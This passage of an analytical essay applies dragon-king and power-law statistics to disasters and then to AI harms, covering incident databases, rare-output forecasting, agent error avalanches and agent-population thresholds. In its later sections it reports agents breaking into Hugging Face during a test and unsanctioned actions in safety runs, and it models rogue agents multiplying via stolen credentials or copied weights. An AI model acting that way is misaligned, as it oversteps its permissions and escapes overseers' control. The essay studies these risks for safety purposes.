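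His stock market example is less clear. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in a day about once every four years. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in 4 million years, yet markets around the world have had many crashes that large in recent decades. Losses on successive days are therefore not independent, but they could be dependent without crashes being a separate class, since ordinary turbulent periods also contain runs of bad days.

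According to *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (Li, Sornette and colleagues, 2024), dragon-kings are most likely when the parts of a system interact strongly and differ little from one another. Power laws appear between the extremes of weakly linked parts, which fail more or less independently, and very strongly linked parts, which fail together. Closer to the strongly linked extreme, a system can produce both a power law and occasional failures of almost all its parts.

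### When protected parts start to fail

Lin, Burghardt and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Organization of Dragon Kings*, simulated a network in which each node has three links and is either weak or strong. A weak node fails as soon as one neighbour fails, while a strong node fails only if two do. The program repeats these steps:

1. It picks a node at random. If the node is strong, it becomes weak and the program picks again. If it is weak, it fails.
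2. The failure spreads until no more nodes fail.
3. The program repairs every failed node.
4. Each weak node that failed has a small chance of becoming strong.

Ageing weakens the network and repairs strengthen it, so the share of weak nodes settles at a steady level that nobody chose.

Weak nodes form clusters surrounded by strong nodes. If one weak node fails, its whole cluster fails. Most of the surrounding strong nodes survive because they have only one link to the cluster. But a strong node with two links to the cluster fails, and its failure can bring down a second cluster through its third link. Strong nodes with one link to each of the two clusters then fail too.

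The chance of this depends on the number of pairs of links leading out of the first cluster, which grows roughly with the square of the cluster's size. The calculation is the same as for shared birthdays, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two match. If a cluster of 1,000 nodes has a 39% chance of bringing down at least one strong node in this way, a cluster of 100 in the same network has a chance of about 0.5%, and a cluster of 3,000 has a 99% chance.

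One strong node's failure does not always lead to collapse. In the simulations, collapse becomes more likely than not when the first cluster exceeds a critical size, which grows as N^0.59, where N is the number of nodes. In a network 100 times larger, the critical size is only about 15 times larger, so a much smaller share of the network has to fail first.

In a network of a million nodes, the smaller failures followed a power law with an exponent of 0.24 up to a cutoff, while each dragon-king caused more than 99.9% of the nodes to fail. When Lin and colleagues made strong nodes unable to fail, the exponent was 0.11 and there were no dragon-kings.

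They also tried distributing the same repair effort differently. Strengthening nodes in randomly chosen clusters made dragon-kings more common than ordinary repair did. Ordinary repair already favours large clusters, because these fail more often and contain more nodes to strengthen. Sampling several clusters and strengthening a node in the largest made dragon-kings rarer by orders of magnitude.

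### A sandpile with two kinds of avalanche

Early experiments on real sand produced huge avalanches at fairly regular intervals, because moving grains drag others along. *Self-Organized Bistability Associated with First-Order Phase Transitions* (di Santo, Burioni and colleagues, 2016) imitates this by changing one rule in Manna's version of the sandpile. A cell that receives grains from two or more neighbours at once topples more easily for one time step.

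This was enough to produce two kinds of avalanche. Ordinary ones nearly followed a power law, though *a* was about 0.5 instead of the usual 0.26. The others swept through the whole pile and were too common to belong to the same power law.

A simplified equation shows why. Let ρ be the share of cells that are toppling, and E the density of grains, measured from the level at which a quiet pile becomes unstable. Then

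dρ/dt = Eρ + Bρ² − ρ³,

where B is positive if toppling makes further toppling sufficiently easier. With B = 2, the quiet state (ρ = 0) is stable as long as E is below 0. An active state, with ρ = 1 + √(1 + E), exists as long as E is above −1. Between −1 and 0 the pile can be in either state, like the lake that can be clear or murky.

Unlike phosphorus in the lake, E responds to the state of the pile. New grains raise E while the pile is quiet. When E reaches 0, activity jumps to ρ = 2 and carries grains over the edge. Losing them lowers E to −1, where the active state disappears and the pile goes quiet again. If B is negative, activity instead grows gradually from zero as E passes 0, and the pile settles near that point, as in ordinary self-organized criticality.

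The equation leaves out noise and distance. In a real pile, activity starts in a small patch, which tends to grow in proportion to its area and to die out in proportion to its perimeter, so a patch above a critical radius keeps expanding. Noise makes this argument only approximate, but di Santo and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. With weak facilitation (a low B), they saw only the usual power law. With moderate facilitation, they saw both a power law and system-wide avalanches. With strong facilitation, the system-wide avalanches dominated and the others stayed small.

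In both models, a catastrophe starts the same way as a small event and becomes different only after it passes a critical size. Sornette's view is therefore closer to Bak's than it first appears. A dragon-king, like a large event in Bak's account, can start small and keep growing, as long as a new mechanism sustains it past the critical size.

### Nuclear accidents

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiles 174 accidents at nuclear energy facilities from 1946 to 2014 that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. The 2011 Fukushima accident accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost. Among accidents since 1980 that cost at least $20 million, costs follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.55.

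The main evidence for dragon-kings comes from radiation releases. The data cover 33 accidents, scored on a scale where each step means ten times as much radiation released. Of the 15 that scored above 3.5, four (Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) scored between 7 and 8, and none between 5 and 7. The slope fitted to the smaller releases would put about four of the 15 between 5 and 7 and about one above 7. A model with a separate class for the largest releases fitted significantly better than a single distribution (p = 0.04).

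That slope is very uncertain. If it were one standard error lower, we would expect more than three accidents above 7, so four would be unremarkable. The gap is harder to attribute to chance, because even with the lower slope we would expect four or five accidents there. But Wheatley and colleagues noticed the gap before they tested for a separate class, and a gap somewhere is much more likely to appear by chance than a gap in a place chosen beforehand.

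The evidence from costs is weaker. The researchers tested the three most expensive accidents since 1980 and got a p-value of about 0.1. Only two of those three, Chernobyl and Fukushima, are among the four large releases. The researchers suggest that accidents become uncontrollable beyond a certain point as failures multiply. This is plausible, but testing it would require more than the scores.

They also found that the distribution of costs changed around 1980, soon after the Three Mile Island accident. Among accidents costing at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, while the tail became heavier. Safety measures may have prevented moderate accidents without preventing the worst ones. Better reporting of smaller accidents would also have lowered the median. Either way, the lower median was not evidence that extreme accidents were less likely.

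### Characteristic earthquakes

Sornette suggests that dragon-kings among earthquakes are what seismologists call characteristic earthquakes. These are supposed to break a whole fault segment at fairly regular intervals, and more often than the Gutenberg-Richter relation implies.

The best-known example is Parkfield, California. In 1985, seismologists gave a 95% probability that another earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike there before 1993, but it came in 2004. Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012), in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884*, point out that the original sequence had only six earthquakes, and that seismologists had selected them afterwards from different catalogues without clear rules. All the earthquakes measured in the area from 1967 to 2005 fit the Gutenberg-Richter relation, but only one of them was of magnitude 6, so the fit is a weak test of how often earthquakes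 of that size occur.

Broader tests are more damaging to the theory. Kagan and colleagues report that forecasts for Pacific segments thought to be due for a large earthquake did worse than forecasts that assumed random timing. The 2004 Sumatra and 2011 Tohoku earthquakes each broke through several supposed segment boundaries.

The strongest reply is that a regional record can hide what happens on single faults. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of a Model of Characteristic Earthquakes*, many single faults follow a power law only for small earthquakes and also have large, nearly periodic ones. Even if each fault had its own characteristic earthquake size, a region with faults of many sizes could still follow a single power law. The regional pattern therefore neither refutes nor supports the theory.

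Li and colleagues give a physical reason to expect two classes of earthquake. In simulations of uniform faults, some earthquakes stop by themselves and probably never exceed magnitude 6 to 6.5, while others continue until they meet a strong barrier. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that great earthquakes in 14 subduction zones follow a different distribution from smaller ones. But a different distribution doesn't necessarily mean more large events than expected. In the worldwide record, the largest earthquakes are rarer than an extrapolation from moderate ones would predict. If two mechanisms are at work, their frequencies happen to match well enough for the extrapolation to be roughly right.

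### Outliers depend on what one expected

To test whether an event is too large for a distribution, one first has to choose the distribution. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, fitted a curve to the largest 10% of events in each dataset, excluding the top 1% so that the suspected outliers could not influence the fit. They then extended the curve and checked whether the largest events fell outside its 95% confidence interval.

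| Record | Result |
|---|---|
| US catastrophe losses, 1990–2004 | None of the three largest was an outlier |
| Nasdaq falls from peak to trough, 1971–2000 | No outliers with a curve fitted to the tail; nearly all of the largest 10% were outliers with one fitted to every fall |
| German electricity prices, 2007–2009 | Outliers only at night |
| Electricity prices in New South Wales, 2007–2009 | Outliers at nearly all daytime hours |

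The three catastrophes were Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the World Trade Center. An earlier study suggested that the first two were outliers, but it fitted one curve to losses of all sizes, and that curve was too steep in the tail. Janczura and Weron similarly conclude that the curve fitted to the Nasdaq is probably wrong, because it makes nearly a tenth of all falls "outliers".

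Electricity prices are better candidates for dragon-kings because their extreme spikes have a known cause. Electricity is hard to store, so some buyers routinely bid the highest price allowed to be sure of getting it. They usually pay much less, but the price can jump to extreme levels when supply is short.

Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, also warn that outlier tests are very sensitive to the distribution chosen. The number of suspected outliers tested also affects the result. If there are several outliers, testing only the largest may find nothing, because the others make it look less unusual. Testing too many together can make ordinary events look like outliers. An analyst who tries several distributions or numbers of outliers and reports the most striking result will find dragon-kings too often.

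### Are dragon-kings easier to predict?

An event can be an outlier without giving any warning. Janczura and Weron write that the claim that dragon-kings are easier to predict "requires proofs", and that identifying a dragon-king is quite different from spotting what will trigger it. But they also cite a study in which spare generating capacity partly predicted when electricity prices would spike.

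Lin and colleagues could predict dragon-kings very accurately in their model, but only once they knew the size of the first cluster to fail. The overall share of weak nodes was usually a poor predictor of when a collapse would come, and the times between past collapses did not help. An engineer with a map of such a network could find the dangerous clusters in advance but would not know when one would fail.

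Sornette and Ouillon (2012) report in *Dragon-kings* that Sornette and others predicted the 2008 collapse in oil prices. One success is weak evidence without a count of failed predictions and false alarms. Sornette and Ouillon concede that the field is "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce.

In *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, Zhuang and Sornette (2026) measure predictability by how much less uncertain a process is than a completely random one with the same average rate. Researchers could score forecasts of dragon-kings and of other large events against that random process. For a fair comparison, they would have to publish the forecasts in advance and define what counts as a dragon-king.

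### Identical records, different catastrophes

Suppose event sizes in two systems follow the same power law, with a = 1, up to 1,000 times the minimum size. In the first system, the power law continues indefinitely. In the second, any event that reaches 1,000 times the minimum keeps growing until it is a million times the minimum. One event in a million gets at least that large in the first system, compared with one in a thousand in the second.

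As long as no event reaches 1,000 times the minimum, the two records are statistically identical, and a power law fits both equally well. A record of 500 events has a 61% chance of containing none that large. A record of the second system needs about 3,000 events to have a 95% chance of including a catastrophe. If the runaway growth began at 100,000 times the minimum, it would need about 300,000 events.

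Small events in a real system may offer some clues about whether it also produces dragon-kings. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, describe a model that produces either a power law alone or a power law with dragon-kings, depending on whether local activity grows faster than avalanches can relieve the stress behind it. The exponent for smaller events is higher when there are dragon-kings, as it is in the models of Lin and of di Santo. An analyst who didn't know the mechanism would find a higher exponent reassuring, because it normally means that large events are rarer. Three models do not establish a rule, but they show that extrapolating from small events can suggest the least danger in the systems where it underestimates the danger most.

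Whether a system produces both can also depend on its size. *Gutenberg Richter and Characteristic Earthquake Behavior in Simple Mean-Field Models* describes a model in which faults below a critical area produce only a power law of earthquake sizes, while larger faults also produce a separate class of earthquakes that break the whole fault. Records from small faults would therefore not reveal what happens on large ones. The model can also stay in either of two modes with the same parameters, so even exact measurements of those parameters might not show which mode a fault is in.

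Experiments can separate the possibilities more directly by changing how strongly the parts interact. Sornette and Ouillon describe one in which researchers gave rats a drug that causes seizures. In nine rats on low doses, seizure energies followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest tolerable doses, there was also a separate class of very large seizures. This is stronger evidence than an outlier in a historical record because the researchers varied the suspected cause.

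When such an experiment on the whole system is too risky, engineers can test its parts. In Lin's network, they could make two neighbours of a strong node fail and see whether the strong node survives. That would reveal more about the chance of a total collapse than thousands of small failures in which no strong node had two failed neighbours.

Timing can help too. In di Santo's sandpile with facilitation, the density of grains rises slowly and drops sharply in a roughly regular cycle, whereas in the ordinary sandpile it varies much less. Activity during a system-wide avalanche grows steadily and then falls steadily, so its graph is a triangle, while the average graph for ordinary avalanches is closer to a semicircle. An observer could measure the build-up of grains before a very large avalanche happened, but would need to see at least one to compare the shapes.

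## What do AI incident records and tests show about the sizes of harm?

Public databases list more than a thousand incidents in which an AI system contributed to harm, but nobody seems to have fitted a frequency-size distribution to their severities and published the result. Tests of AI systems come closer to what seismologists do, because researchers can repeat them thousands of times and count every failure. However, most tests measure how often a failure happens and give little information about how much harm it would do.

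### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database collects reports submitted by the public, and many of these reports come from the press. Its *Defining an "AI Incident"* contrasts the database's approach with aviation, where an "accident" involves death or substantial damage and an "incident" involves only a much higher risk of an accident. AI has no equally clear definition, so the editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. A rise in the number of recorded incidents may therefore be partly due to new rules.

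The AI Incident Tracker, an MIT project, uses a language model to classify the incidents in this database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, when it covered 1,498 incidents. The largest group was 567 harms by malicious actors, which according to MIT are mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Another 314 were failures or limitations of AI systems, and 243 involved discrimination or toxic content. Only about 2% of incidents happened before the system's release.

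The tracker grades each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. It grades direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, so each incident gets 30 grades. MIT reports that the language model's grades match an expert consensus about as closely as two experts' grades match each other, but advises treating any patterns as only indicative.

Most of the grades are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are graded 1 and 10 are graded 5. MIT's *Harm Severity* reports that only one incident scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. AI may rarely damage the environment directly, or the damage may be too gradual for anyone to report as an incident.

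### Grades are not sizes

Fitting a power law requires knowing how much larger one event is than another, but Giudici and colleagues stress that the grades only rank events. If each grade means ten times the loss of the grade below, grade 5 starts at 10,000 times the loss of grade 1. A little under 1% of financial harms reach grade 5, which implies an exponent a of about 0.5. If each grade means only three times the loss, the same counts imply an exponent of about 1.1.

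The difference between the exponents matters most for losses far above the minimum for grade 5, the top grade. With the lower exponent, about one in 40 grade-5 losses would be at least a thousand times that minimum, compared with about one in 2,000 with the higher exponent. The top grade also limits how well the scale separates severe events. A 2018 aviation incident that harmed passengers and crew scores 4 for physical harm in the tracker, so an event a thousand times worse could score only one grade higher.

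Giudici and colleagues measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the severity grades, which avoids assigning a size to each grade. Environmental harm scores highest on their main index, at 0.461, because nearly all its incidents have the lowest grade. The index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same grade. They warn that a high value does not mean greater severity, so the index is a poor guide to the most severe incidents.

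Other severity ratings have similar problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined autonomous-vehicle incidents and used a rating of national-security impact as a stand-in for severity. That rating put 96% of the incidents in the two lowest classes and did not count fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018 as severe.

A count of victims would be more useful. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) found that a power law with a = 0.74 plausibly fits the number of victims in a record of cyber incidents. Under that fit, incidents with ten times as many victims are about 5.5 times rarer. An analyst could run the same test on AI incidents if the databases had reliable victim counts for enough of them.

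### Small errors and severe errors

The closest thing to a Gutenberg-Richter relation for AI concerns wrong answers. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 open-weight language models 10,000 factual questions each. Other language models graded each answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). A pure power law was not the best fit for any model. For 13 of them, the best fit was a stretched exponential, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law.

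Wang also tested whether small errors predict severe ones, using criteria set in advance. The test used the slope of the errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions. Models with higher predictions tended to make a larger number of severe errors, with a rank correlation of 0.44. But only 4 of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were too low.

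On average, the slopes were nearly the same for easy and hard questions. Hard questions raised the number of errors at every level of severity, but the size of the increase could not be predicted from the answers to easy questions. This is a failure of stationarity, the same problem that arises when predicting the number of fires in a dry year from the number in wet years.

Coarse grades were a problem here too. When Wang merged the nine grades into five, one fewer than the MIT tracker has, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original. Wang's grades measure how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it causes, and even an invented court ruling does little harm if nobody relies on it.

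### What gets into the record

Journalists and volunteers decide much of what the databases contain. *RiskNet* (2026) groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents, about 36 times as many incidents as in the MIT data. The number of reports per incident has a heavy tail, with a fitted exponent of about 2.53. If that is the density exponent, as is usual, a is about 1.5. But these counts measure media attention, and a fake video of a celebrity may get more coverage than a fatal accident.

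Selective reporting can also distort the recorded sizes of real harms. Suppose that harms follow a power law with a = 1, and that each tenfold increase in harm doubles the chance that someone reports it. The recorded harms will have an exponent of about 0.7. Once harms are large enough that nearly all are reported, the exponent returns to 1. An analyst who extrapolated the lower exponent a thousandfold beyond that point would predict about eight times too many very large harms.

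### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

Road-safety researchers can calculate deaths per mile because someone estimates the miles driven. Nobody has a comparable figure for total AI use, so *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports a substitute. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in insuring AI, did the analysis.

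The company built one index of incidents and another of use. The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of banned accounts. The use index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text processed and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the use index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

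The fall does not depend on any single data series, and Trout and colleagues report that it persisted in 44 of 45 variants that left out one or two series. But those variants cannot remove a bias that several series share. As AI becomes routine, the press may lose interest in ordinary failures, and they suspect that this growing underreporting is substantial. Underreporting could explain the whole decline only if the share of incidents recorded had fallen by four-fifths.

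The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold while daily messages rose 5.8-fold, so the number per message fell by about 12%. Better detection could have raised the counts and hidden a larger fall. The incident index also mixes harms that happened with attempts that the companies stopped, and its trend rests on three yearly values. The trend is reasonable evidence that use has grown faster than recorded incidents, but much weaker evidence that AI has become five times safer per use.

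The evidence that the largest losses are growing comes from individual cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in its AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues also point to a growing number of wrongful-death suits, each of which they think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

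Because there are more AI incidents, the largest loss would tend to grow even if incidents were no worse on average. In a power law, the largest of n events grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/a), so 3.8 times as many incidents would make it about 4 times larger if a = 1 and 14 times larger if a = 0.5. The increase from one air fare to tens of millions of dollars is much bigger than either. However, Trout and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, and the list covers only recent generative AI. The aviation incident of 2018 was far more serious than a wrong refund policy, so the examples do not show that the worst harms from automated systems in general are growing.

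Insurers have to consider the two trends together. If incidents per use fall by 80% and the average loss grows fivefold, the expected loss per use stays the same. Many small losses can also come from one cause. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could affect thousands of customers at once. A database that listed each customer's loss separately would show this one event as many small ones.

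The systems also change faster than records accumulate. AI agents are systems that plan and take actions with little supervision. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or about eightfold in a year. A record of what agents did in 2024 describes systems that could do much less than those of 2026, and extending the record further back adds data from systems that are even less similar.

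### Forecasting rare outputs

Testers know how many queries they send, which solves the problem of counting use. But a test may involve a thousand queries, while people send deployed models billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to address part of this difference in scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

A language model's answers vary at random, so a query that it nearly always refuses may still produce a dangerous answer once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They can often calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular harmful text, even if the query has never produced a harmful answer.

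Jones and colleagues base their forecast on a pattern that extreme-value theory suggests for the highest of these probabilities. Suppose that the most effective query in 100 succeeds once in 10^8 attempts, and the most effective in 1,000 succeeds once in 10^4. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the most effective query in 10,000 will succeed once in 100 attempts, and the most effective in 100,000 once in 10. In practice the exponent need not halve each time, so they use the ten highest probabilities in the test to estimate how fast it shrinks.

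The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested four of the company's models. For 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

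A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the queries, underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method that used only the ten highest. Typical queries were a poor guide to the most effective ones, much as small and medium Canadian fires were a poor guide to the largest.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries. This chance can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce one. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

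The same approach worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions for its role, then forecast the highest probability that it would choose the bad option. The average error was 0.05 overall, but 0.14 when the test had found no instructions that made the bad option more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it would do.

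The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, so they don't show whether the forecasts hold over a millionfold increase, such as from a thousand queries to a billion. They also assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt to the model and customers may find new uses for it. Either change could make the forecast too low, even if the curve fitted the test data well.

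Even a perfect forecast of this kind could predict, for example, how often a model will provide dangerous instructions, but not how many people will follow them or how much harm will result.

### Avalanches of error in agents

In the conference paper *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2027) looked for self-organized criticality in agents working on long tasks. At each step, they measured the error as the difference between the situation the agent's actions implied and the real one, such as the actual contents of a database. They defined an avalanche as an unbroken run of steps with errors above a threshold, and its size as the sum of those errors.

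The errors came in clusters. Simulated customer service for a shop produced more large bursts of errors than independent errors at the same average rate would have. But a log-normal distribution or a power law with a cutoff fitted the avalanche sizes better than a pure power law. A simple model without criticality, in which the agent switches at random between a good and a bad condition, also explained part of the clustering.

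As Song and Cai allowed an agent more steps in a puzzle, its largest avalanche of errors grew from 7 to 490. This resembles a sandpile, where the cutoff in avalanche size rises with the size of the grid. However, a longer task also leaves room for longer runs of error. An agent that lost track early and never recovered would produce the same growth, so this is weak evidence for self-organized criticality.

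In the puzzle, where stress was added deliberately, the amount of stress predicted failure very well, with a score of 0.979. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run had more stress than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the simulated shop, where stress arose naturally, the score was only 0.616. Task difficulty predicted failure there about as well, and combining the two improved the prediction only slightly over difficulty alone.

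Stress in the puzzle was a control parameter that the experimenters set, so a sharp rise in failures as they increased it does not show that agents move towards a critical point by themselves. Song and Cai accept that their evidence does not support a universal or sharply defined critical regime.

The evidence for two stable states is also weak. If a mistaken belief were like the murky state of a lake, agents would tend to get stuck in it. In a simulated household, agents had an estimated 0.97 chance of recovering from a mistaken state, compared with a 0.82 chance of leaving a correct one.

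These errors can be hard to see from outside. Song and Cai found that agents often kept taking valid actions after losing track of the overall task, so a log of rejected or invalid actions would leave out much of the build-up of errors.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation...*, an August 2026 report by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

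This event has no obvious size. An incident database would count one incident, a study of cascades might count 700 agents, and an insurer would want the cost to Hugging Face. Each measure gives a different distribution of event sizes, and an event that involves more agents does not necessarily do more damage.

About 58% of the agents took part, but that share alone cannot establish how the behaviour spread. In a simple epidemic model where agents influence one another at random, it would imply a reproduction number R of about 1.5. However, the agents faced similar tasks, and many could have made the same choice independently, in which case R could be close to zero. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing what each agent had seen before it joined.

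A single breach is also weak evidence of how often such breaches happen. If one occurs in a given period, the 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from one breach every 40 periods to between five and six per period.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4% to 14%. This rate applies to the models, tasks and safeguards in those runs. Estimating how often ordinary users would see such actions would require runs that resemble ordinary use.

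A sample of 122 runs is also too small to show much about rarer and more serious actions. A kind of action that never appeared in the sample could still occur in up to 2.4% of runs, or 24,000 in a million.

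## Which AI harms could have a threshold?

Failure rates like these could be a poor guide to a harm that has a threshold. Researchers have proposed thresholds for populations of AI agents that keep growing, for groups of agents that change their opinion together, for AI research that speeds itself up, and for systems that behave well until they could seize control. They have observed only the opinion threshold, and only in simulations.

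### Agents that add more agents

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) examines when a population of AI agents acting without permission could sustain itself. Agents could multiply by stealing credentials for a commercial AI service, running a freely available model on hacked computers, or copying their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server. They could also recruit agents already running, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. The population shrinks when agents run out of computing budget or defenders shut them down.

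If agents work alone, each makes one attempt per round to gain access to more computers and succeeds with probability q. Each success adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a share μ of its members each round. The number of agents, N, therefore changes by N(κq − μ) per round. As in the branching process, the population grows only if each agent more than replaces itself, which requires q to be above μ/κ. Whether it grows doesn't depend on its size, because doubling N doubles both additions and losses.

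In the version with collaboration, all N agents make one joint attempt. If it succeeds, every member can use the new access, so the population gains κN agents. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. A larger group can search deeper, but each extra level multiplies the work, so the gains diminish. The chance of success is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−c).

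Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents, and c determines how fast the failure rate falls as the group grows. The population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ, which gives a critical size of

N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/c).

Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, a population needs a 20% success rate to grow, and c is 0.035. Doubling the group to 32 raises its success rate to only about 12%. A population of 16 declines, but one above about 463 grows, even though the individual agents are no more capable. A laboratory that tested groups of up to 16 would correctly conclude that they die out, but could wrongly assume that a group of a thousand would too.

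This is a toy model, and its parameters are assumptions, not measurements of agents that add agents. The critical size is very sensitive to them:

| Change to the example | Critical number of agents |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| c = 0.025 | about 1,800 |
| c = 0.069 | about 90 |
| Growth requires 15% success | about 80 |
| Growth requires 25% success | about 2,900 |
| Useful work grows as N^0.72 instead of N | 1,714 |
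| Large groups get in their own way | 761, but groups above 2,610 decline |

The values 0.025 and 0.069 are the lowest and highest that Crawley and Tanaka obtained from OpenAI's results on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities. Each fit uses only three group sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents), and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extrapolating from the fits. There may also be no critical size. In one version of the example, a shared communication channel limits how much useful work a group can do, and every population declines when c is below about 0.026.

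Two of the model's assumptions make unlimited growth easier. The first is that each success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. The second is that defenders remove the same share of a large population as of a small one, although a large one should be easier to notice. If each success added a fixed number of agents instead, losses would eventually exceed additions.

The equation also tracks the average population, which can differ from the typical one. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, a success enlarges the population by 40% and a failure shrinks it by 10%. At the critical success rate of 20%, the average stays constant, but one success and four failures leave a population 8% smaller. To grow, a typical population would need a success rate of about 24%, which requires about 1,900 agents.

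Small tests can reveal such a threshold if they measure how success changes with group size. In the example, distinguishing the success rates of groups of 16 and 32 agents would take about 1,700 attempts at each size. Distinguishing 16 from 463 would take only about 100 attempts at each size, but would require testing a group large enough that it might take off. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing group size gradually in controlled environments and re-estimating the threshold for every new model. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16 agents.

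### Groups that settle on the opinion their members disfavour

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents, usually 50 to a group, that all ran the same language model. At each step, the program picked one agent, showed it all the others' current opinions and asked which of two opinions it supported. Agents had no memory, even of their own last answer. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control versus gun rights to pizza versus pasta.

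Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. For almost all models and pairs, the chance that an agent chose A was close to ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The parameter β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning. The group's opinion is steady when

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

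If agents conform weakly or lean strongly towards one side, this equation has one solution, and the group always ends up on the side its members favour. Otherwise it has three solutions, of which the outer two are stable and the middle one is unstable, as in the fold equation.

For example, with β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time. A group of 50 can still settle with only about three supporters of A, and tends to if it starts with fewer than about 14. If agents chose A more than 74% of the time when the group was evenly divided, the group could no longer settle in that low-support state.

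A group could stay with the position its members disfavoured for more than 60% of pairs of positions with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. Groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always came to favour self-identification. When 35 of the 50 started in favour of biological sex classification, some runs ended with the group favouring it, and when 45 did, almost all runs ended that way. With renewable energy against fossil fuels, the group moved to renewable energy from every starting point.

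De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to the side it disfavoured, and the group stayed there after they left. On energy, even 225 shifted the group only while they were present. For some other pairs, the number needed was less than a tenth of the group.

The researchers predicted these tipping points by estimating β and h from single agents' choices, then calculating how many stubborn agents it would take to tip the group. In simulations, the averages followed the predictions closely, though individual cases varied. This is good evidence that experimenters can sometimes locate a threshold without crossing it. But the researchers did this by showing agents many different majorities. They would have learned much less from watching a group in near-agreement, because its members almost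 never see a large majority on the other side.

However, this study measured opinions rather than harms. It calls a group "misaligned" if it settles against its members' leaning, which could be harmless or even an improvement. The agents exchanged no arguments and had to choose between two labels with little or no reasoning. Changing the wording of the prompt moved some pairs across the boundary. The agents' own leaning tended to be weaker in groups of up to 500, so tests on groups of 50 could underestimate the problem.

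Conformity could do damage if, for instance, agents approved an unsafe change to a program because other agents had. Testers could use the same method there, varying the number of approvals an agent sees and measuring how its decision changes.

### AI research that speeds up AI research

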